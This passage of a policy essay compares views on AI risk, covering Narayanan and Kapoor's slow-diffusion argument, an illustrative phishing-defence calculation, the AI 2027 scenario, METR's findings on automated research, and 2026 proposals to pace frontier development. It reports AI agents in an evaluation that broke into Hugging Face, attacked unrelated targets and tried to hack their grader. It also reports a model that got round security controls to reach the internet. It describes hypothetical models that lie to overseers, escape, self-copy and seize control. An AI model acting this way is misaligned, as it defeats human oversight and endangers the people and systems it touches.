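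Loss of control would come about through misalignment, in which a system acts against its developer's or user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the second and fourth steps here. A system has to do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and one that took instructions absurdly literally would fail early. A deceptive system might pass those tests and misbehave once it had enough power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to watch it. The security measures that keep out human attackers would also obstruct a rogue system.

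They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different, because more observation will do little to settle its probability. The prospect of resolving the uncertainty is a good reason to study misalignment, and in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* Narayanan says he is glad that people do. But it does not show that the risk is small. A space agency could sensibly start designing a deflection mission at 2% if waiting for better measurements might leave too little time to build it.

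Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal technology, then inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophes. Misuse is their main concern only among dangers that could become catastrophic. People using AI for their own ends cause both kinds of harm.

### AI-written phishing under two approaches

Suppose a criminal wants employees of a large company to type their passwords into a fake login page. He uses AI to search their social-media profiles, pick promising targets and write each one a personal email.

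A policy of restriction tries to stop criminals from using AI models for tasks such as phishing. Developers train models to refuse phishing requests, and governments might license strong models and forbid open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor think refusals fail because no single request need look criminal. A friendly email about a late invoice could be ordinary business, and only the criminal's own program connects it to a fake page. To judge his intent, the model would need much more personal information about its users, which hackers could then steal. A provider might still notice one account requesting thousands of such emails, so restriction has some use, but the criminal could split the work between providers or run an open-weight model himself.

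Under a policy of resilience, the company strengthens every defence that stands between the criminal's email and an employee's password. Suppose the criminal sends 10,000 emails. The company's filter stops 95% of them, so 500 arrive. One recipient in ten clicks on the link, and browsers block the fake page for 80% of those, so ten employees give away their passwords. Now suppose AI makes the emails three times as persuasive, so that 30% of recipients click and the criminal gets 30 passwords. If the company improves its filter so that only 150 emails arrive, he gets nine, and the company doesn't need to know whether a person or a model wrote the emails.

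The numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that AI improves the emails without making them harder to filter. A model that can fool employees may well fool the filter too. Nine stolen passwords may also be enough for an attacker, so the company has to restrict what each account can access. Phishing suits this approach because it happens constantly and most attacks do limited damage, so defenders can learn from their failures, which they would not be able to do with an engineered pandemic.

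### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think such policies would be hard to enforce, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost of training keeps falling. They also expect the policies to leave the market to a few companies. If thousands of products relied on the same model, one flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone leaked the model, a country that had relied on keeping such models scarce would have few other defences. Only researchers at those few companies would have enough access to study the models' safety.

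Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative has four parts. First, governments would protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. Second, they would build the capacity to respond, for example by hiring more technical experts. Third, they would set up early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers and encourage defenders to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different views of AI will agree on these three parts. The fourth is to promote competition and wide access, including through open release of models. The two admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

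Narayanan and Kapoor want policies to be robust, meaning that they should still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Open release of the most capable models' weights is the part of their programme that meets this standard least well, because a developer cannot recall files that thousands of people have downloaded.

The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, agrees that anyone who expects AI to break with all earlier technology should carry the burden of proof. But he thinks resilience has become a catch-all, and that in their later essays the pair show less anger than before about a few companies and investors controlling AI. Early-warning systems and research grants would not change who controls it.

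Narayanan and Kapoor ask for robust policies because they distrust estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. A car insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate it from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They want governments to fund research into how criminals actually use AI, which researchers know very little about, and to require reports of harmful incidents, because existing databases depend on what journalists choose to cover. They also want officials to consider whether any AI policy would make evidence easier or harder to gather.

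On this view, the regulator with thirty new staff might assign half of them to test the defences of hospitals and power companies, and the rest to collect reports of AI-assisted attacks. Tests of whether a frontier model can evade its supervisors would come later.

### What the adoption figures show

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. But they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, which would raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

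Businesses have adopted more AI since then. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The wording of the question did not change, so it cannot explain the rise. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years, though new technologies rarely spread at a steady pace. The figure also counts firms that occasionally draft a letter with AI the same as firms that have reorganised around it.

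Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. If these self-reported figures are roughly right, many businesses have expanded their use of a new tool without yet earning more from it, much like the early owners of electrified factories.

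Software should be the hardest case for the view that general AI will change the world slowly, because programmers took up AI early and can distribute their work instantly. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Similarly, Narayanan wrote in a September 2026 note that many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers, and that it is unclear how much their users have gained.

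Researchers disagree more about jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The journalist Derek Thompson saw less disruption in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his evidence in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026): economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

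Both accounts could be right, since an occupation can grow while employers hire fewer beginners. The gap for young workers may also have causes other than AI, such as a general slowdown in hiring. AI experts have misjudged occupations before. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that official projections now show the profession growing for decades.

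Narayanan and Kapoor think ChatGPT's quick rise to 100 million users, a standard example of much faster adoption by consumers, is misleading because it counts curious people trying something new. About a year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

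AI can do harm even when its use is shallow. By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were writing that the spread of AI companions, and cases of "AI psychosis" linked to chatbots that flatter their users, had surprised most observers. These harms could arise once many people were talking to chatbots, without any company having to reorganise first.

### Where slow adoption gives little protection

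The adoption figures cover millions of firms, but AI research would be automated inside a handful of companies that write the software, rent or own the computers, and decide for themselves how to work. They need no customers or regulatory approval to use a new model on their own research. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a view shared by many people in AI safety, which is that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. If the first two predictions came true, a dangerous system could exist while most hospitals were still in the early stages of adopting AI.

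There are signs that AI is beginning to automate AI development. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two automation will raise each leading laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It says recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The study of coding activity and releases is a reason to doubt that progress has risen as much as code output.

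Narayanan and Kapoor first replied that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. A better design does not shorten a drug trial or provide access to data that a ministry withholds. In his September note, Narayanan adds that automating tasks differs from speeding up a field. Individual scientists have become more productive while, by most measures, science as a whole has slowed, and researchers who consult similar models may converge on similar ideas. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. These replies are stronger against predictions of a sudden economic transformation than against predictions of a sudden gain in hacking ability, because a laboratory could develop and test hacking ability almost entirely on computers.

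Narayanan has also conceded more over time. The 2025 essay held that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. By September he was writing that human control could break down if AI research became a closed loop without people, and that regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power. Regulators would then watch the laboratories as well as the products, as people with short timelines have long demanded.

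Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that AI spreads slowly is reassuring about jobs but worrying about resilience to cyberattacks, because organisations that are slow to adopt AI will also be slow to adopt AI defences. A criminal can use a new model on the day he gets it, while a hospital has to find money, hire someone and test every change on equipment that keeps patients alive.

An attack in July 2026 supports both sides. AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only later, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics*. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that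 defenders are at a disadvantage when they cannot use strong models. But no criminal had ordered the attack, so non-catastrophic misalignment now looks less speculative than it did in their essay.

The months that followed were bad for computer security in general. In *AI #191*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz described what was probably the worst day in the field's history. A leak had exposed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, a day before a fix was ready. In *AI #195*, he reported a further rise in incidents, which the organisations concerned attributed to AI traffic overloading their systems, hurried patches and other causes besides attacks. He does not show that AI-assisted criminals caused any of this, but the hurried patches suggest that defending a system quickly can create problems of its own.

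### The 2026 reply on extraordinary intervention

Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but disagreed about danger. He thought AI was abnormal because new models gain abilities that even their developers do not expect, and he was open to extraordinary government action, such as stopping a company from releasing a model. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the case for it must be.

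They point out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. That effort had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent ingredient, and by their estimate publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. The American government once tried to contain encryption software with export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

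People who hold this view accept some limits on AI. They regard export controls on AI chips as a modest measure, and think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. How much that time helps depends on the defender. A large software company might patch most of its products in four months, but a small hospital whose supplier takes a year to update its equipment would gain almost nothing unless someone spent those months helping it.

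Narayanan and Kapoor find some reassurance in the history of programs that search software for flaws. These programs have outperformed unaided people for years and anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own code. In the early days of the internet, though, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. To avoid a repeat, Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws in their systems. To protect against biological attacks, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology, tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that the United States now has a national policy on screening orders for nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes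 DNA.

Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government is not known for managing such things. Restrictions are tempting because a president can impose them on a few companies alone. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a government that neglects resilience now will end up with restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. But someone who shares their low opinion of the government could conclude instead that a second-best policy officials can carry out is better than a good one they cannot. Which policy is better depends partly on how quickly attackers' tools improve, so this position needs a forecast of cyber capability even if it doesn't need one for general AI.

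### What would count against the slow view

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a single model release, impressive or disappointing, should change anyone's mind, because their argument concerns what happens after release. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in their essay rose, but they thought some of the new readers had misunderstood it. They also decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045, which frustrates the *AI 2027* forecasters. The two groups were already preparing a joint statement on where they agree.

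Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments in which an AI system persuades people to give a small sum to charity, because people often do that anyway, but no ethics board would approve a trial in which the system persuaded people to do something ruinous.

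Rapid adoption of AI in consequential work would also count against their view. In 2025 they knew of no example, even in unregulated areas, and they called the adoption rate of new applications a key measure to follow. Their case for open access to security tools depends on those tools helping defenders more than attackers, so a lasting shift towards attackers would undermine it. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on benchmarks, into a warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a field. If a field changed within months of agents reaching that point, that would be strong evidence against the view that change will be slow.

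They also accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, and that if it is wrong, it is probably completely wrong rather than slightly. Of all these developments, recursive self-improvement may be the hardest to observe in time, because government surveys track adoption in public, but most of the evidence on research automation belongs to the companies doing it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* warns that AI could begin to advance dramatically faster without most policymakers noticing, especially in the early stages.

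## The case that general AI is close and should set today's priorities

People who think general AI is close worry most about the automation of AI research, because it could speed up progress so much that too little time would be left to deal with anything else. In their view, AI systems would surpass human researchers before anyone could verify what goals those systems were pursuing. Rival states would steal the models and spread the danger, and anyone who still controlled the most advanced systems would gain great power over everyone else. They think all this might happen within a few years, so they would set today's priorities by when they expect it to happen.

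### How the danger could develop

The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made algorithmic progress 50% faster, so the company achieves in one week what would have taken a week and a half without AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a progress multiplier of 1.5. It includes the time that experiments take, so tripling the speed at which engineers write code would raise it by much less than three. It also covers only better algorithms, which they credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power. If computing power kept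 growing at its old rate, a multiplier of m would speed up overall progress by a factor of about

(1 + m) / 2,

which is 1.25 for Agent-1.

Faster research also reaches its limits sooner. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year. If research became 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers ran out of improvements. Even so, five to ten years of progress would take between 18 and 37 days.

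China could raise its research speed by nearly 50% by stealing Agent-1's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. OpenBrain is working to protect itself against criminal gangs and disloyal employees but has barely begun to defend itself against states. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so it merges its companies' research into one national effort. Its spies think they can steal the weights only once, so they must choose between taking Agent-1 and waiting for a better model.

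AI 2027 describes a scenario in which Agent-2, a model built by a fictional company called OpenBrain, triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, copy itself and evade detection, though they cannot tell whether it would want to. China steals OpenBrain's best model soon afterwards. Later models automate coding and then research, until the company's researchers mostly watch the models work. One of these models develops goals of its own, and the researchers catch it lying about research into its internals that might have revealed those goals. The evidence is frightening but inconclusive, China is only months behind, and the executives and officials deciding what to do would lose power by slowing down.

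The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on, the government deploys the system throughout the military, and the system kills everyone once it has enough robots to manage without people. In the other, the government merges the leading American projects, brings in outside researchers and returns to a design whose reasoning people can monitor. The merged project builds an obedient superintelligence, but it obeys a small committee of executives and officials.

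Kokotajlo and colleagues offer this scenario as one possible future. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for general AI to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later, and they thought the events of 2027 could happen up to about five times faster or slower. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends. The later chapters, which contain nearly all the steps that lead to catastrophe, are much less certain.

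### Which links have evidence behind them

The best evidence for the first two links comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI itself. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting people rather than making important contributions alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

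AI is already helping with AI research, and it is reasonable to estimate that this speeds up progress at one company. Predictions of runaway acceleration are still extrapolations. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolated from METR's estimate and now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work.

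The third link combines a known weakness with a guess. The weakness is that developers can write down the goals they want a model to have and train it on them, but cannot confirm that the training worked. A model that values honesty and one that is honest only because human raters reward it give the same answers on every test the raters can mark. They may behave differently once the work is too hard for people to check, which is when the difference matters. Researchers hope to tell such models apart by examining their internals, but their methods are not yet good enough. The guess is that a superhuman AI researcher would have dangerous goals, which a company could not rule out without a reliable test.

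Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights too. The recipe should be easier to steal, because the weights fill several terabytes while an employee can memorise an idea. The last step in the argument, from control of AI to control of society, is the most speculative. Today's rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse orders, and fully obedient AI systems could replace these people. But this assumes that AI can do those jobs soon after it can do research, which Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute.

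The five links are less likely to all hold than any one of them is. For illustration, if each had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But the danger does not require all five. The first three would be enough to produce a superhuman researcher that nobody can check, and the chance of those three holding would be about 34%.

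### Why the failures of 2026 might be warnings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recent accidents are a warning of future catastrophe. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did little economic damage, but he points out that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He thinks a more capable group with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he does not treat the attack as one company's mistake.

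The argument assumes that AI's abilities will improve faster than alignment and containment. That is plausible if the behaviour comes from training itself, because companies will keep rewarding models for high scores and some models will keep finding improper ways to get them. It is less plausible if the main cause was a badly secured test environment, which engineers can fix. The cause matters for a forecast because better security would prevent a repeat of a failure caused by the test environment, but might only delay a repeat of one caused by training. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers it irrelevant whether the cause was uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence, because the hacks were real either way. In either case, a company that was careless with these agents could be careless with stronger ones.

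The failures also give researchers something to study. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone. Studying alignment on them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

### What should come first on this view

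The most urgent task is to learn how to align AI systems, and how to verify that they are aligned, before they automate AI research. While people still build each new model, they can inspect the work. Once AI does the research, people would depend on one generation of AI to build and check the next. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's AI uses that position to make its successor loyal to itself. Alignment research finished two years after automation may therefore be too late to use.

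Security of model weights comes next, because a developer's safeguards achieve little if thieves can run the same model without them. Security also makes it easier to slow down, since a company whose lead is safe from theft can use some of that time for testing.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, with access similar to employees'. They would assess training as well as finished models, report incidents, and check whether companies follow their own safety practices. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The redactions in METR's report show a limit to this, because evaluators may learn something alarming and be unable to publish the proof. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. On this view, the regulator with thirty new staff would probably send most of them to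 the laboratories and require full reports, even if the public saw only a summary.

Limits on concentrated power are necessary because a system that reliably does what its owner wants is dangerous if the owner wants to rule. Alignment alone could therefore still lead to the committee in the scenario's second ending. An agreed slowdown would give people time for all the other tasks. The introduction to the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* suggests better security around biological laboratories as another possible use of that time, so slowing down could also help against misuse.

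People who expect general AI soon give many present harms lower priority. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats content labelling, deepfakes and child safety as ordinary regulatory questions. He would accept federal laws that override state laws on these, but wants states to remain free to regulate frontier AI. He thinks safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. The same reasoning gives biased scoring programs lower priority, because courts and legislatures could still correct them in 2030, while nobody could correct an extinction or a permanent seizure of power.

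This is a good reason to spend the next hour or dollar on the irreversible danger, if doing so would reduce it. But harms that society can correct are often permanent for the victims. A patient wrongly passed over because of a risk score may die before anyone fixes the program. If general AI took until 2045 instead of 2027, such patients would remain a lower priority for nearly two more decades. Misuse would lose less priority, since Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism alongside loss of control, and in the scenario the training that makes Agent-1 useful for research also makes it a good hacker.

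### Plans for slowing down

Calls to slow AI development multiplied in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing it, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control because leading laboratories in several countries would have to agree to it.

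On 9 July the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, a much more detailed proposal first reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). It is another scenario, but the group presents it as a recommendation. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments follow "Plan A" to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan starts with an agreement to pause research on AI capabilities temporarily. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that each country declares its computing infrastructure and the world stops training new models. Inspectors might verify the halt by checking that data centres run only existing models. The countries then negotiate a longer arrangement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the result as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and spread the technology's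 power widely.

Plan A is meant to use a pause before it fails. The plan's supporters reject a permanent pause because they expect it to collapse within years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps between more hostile governments. They also think that the longer a pause lasted, the more likely it would be that a secret project would build superintelligence while everyone else kept the agreement.

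Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the plan avoids the hardest part of the negotiation. To attract China, the plan offers access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up. Those are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspections would not settle this disagreement, which is about who gains from the deal rather than who cheats. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation instead. It defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level appears within a jurisdiction, so one country could start alone.

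Employees then made a more modest request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that on 28 July they published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development if that became necessary. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which may help explain why so many people signed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatures and says that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

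The companies had a reason to want outside help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory would prefer that everyone slowed down, but each gains by continuing whatever the others do, so all continue. A verified agreement with penalties would change these incentives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast after the Hugging Face breach that companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

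Amodei went further on 12 September and asked for AI development to slow down. The first of his three steps was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to immediately. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. The third was for democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he still wanted to restrict exports of advanced chips to China and protect models against theft.

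Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to reduce the danger described in *AI 2027*, where the company uses its most advanced models for its own research before anyone else has them.

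Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto, President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

### What companies and governments did

OpenAI paused first, and Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to stop training. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted its largest planned run ten days later. In September it again delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model got round security controls and reached the internet.

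The American government chose voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). In the same month, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

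On 10 November Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models.

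UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, was moving more than 100 others, and had begun training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

The delay is small compared with the acceleration. If a company worked at twice its historical pace but stopped for six weeks, it would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. The 14-day wait also does little to slow research, because the company can keep using its previous models. The wait may be useful mainly as a rule that companies or legislators can later tighten.

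In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed legislation to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. He rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Later that day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence and adjusting the limits over time. Mowshowitz still considered Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. By early December the two leading companies had accepted that they should slow down, but no government had required them to.

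### Motives, methods and costs

One objection is that AI companies profit from making their products sound powerful. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was genuine and that Amodei probably wanted to continue at full speed. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks in its headline whether the companies wanted a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Anthropic had more to gain than most, since it went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, less than two weeks before announcing its delay.

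The AI Futures Project, however, sells no AI models, and METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and computing credits. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much progress was speeding up, which would be odd if Anthropic were trying to exaggerate its power. A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. The profit motive is still a reason to demand independent evidence, and the evidence so far calls for caution because of the redactions.

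Other critics doubt that current methods can lead to general AI. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that language models lack a proper model of the physical world, which he thinks a system needs in order to plan reliably. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks cope badly with cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. If they are right, companies could spend a great deal on larger models without getting general AI.

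People with short timelines can reply that a system could speed up AI research without being general AI. Much of this research consists of writing code and running experiments, where a computer can often check the result, so a system that could never do physical work such as plumbing might still help. Faster research might then discover whatever method is missing. Kokotajlo and colleagues count such changes of method as part of algorithmic progress. This reply is weaker than it looks, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the problem of finding a new approach to intelligence is very poorly specified.

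A needless slowdown would also lead to deaths that advanced AI could have prevented. Amodei acknowledges this, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would prevent three million deaths a year, so that a two-year delay would result in six million more deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to reduce the chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive by 0.075 percentage points. A reduction that small seems achievable, but nobody can measure it, and a slowdown could increase the danger if it only gave the lead to a less careful developer.

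The AI Futures Project replies that slowing AI development need not mean giving up its benefits. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor. In its Plan A, the economy still grows very rapidly, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. These projections depend on the same forecasts of AI's power that lead the project to favour a slowdown. If AI turned out to be much weaker, a slowdown would sacrifice less growth than the plan assumes, but it would also prevent less harm.

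## The case for acting on specific dangerous capabilities, whatever the date of general AI

The people who design capability thresholds want to set priorities without the forecasts of general AI that the case for a slowdown depends on. They would act on each dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, when tests show that a model has it or soon will.

People hold this view in different forms. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first harms to whole societies will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre everywhere else. For example, an expert who wanted to make a new pathogen would need a model that was strong in biology, whatever its other abilities. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, concentrates on misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*,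 she asks how society can prepare for an ability before criminals get it. AI developers' safety frameworks are narrower, since they mostly govern what the developer must do.

Transformer's description does not fit the leading models well. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed many security specialists in 2026, is a general-purpose model that is good at many other things. But the argument depends only on dangerous abilities arriving at different times, some before general AI.

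### How a capability threshold works

A developer names a harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. It then defines the ability that would make the harm much more likely, tests its models for that ability, and sets the safeguards that any model with the ability must have. Defining the ability takes the most judgement, because a model that is "good at hacking" might be useful for teaching or for carrying out attacks.

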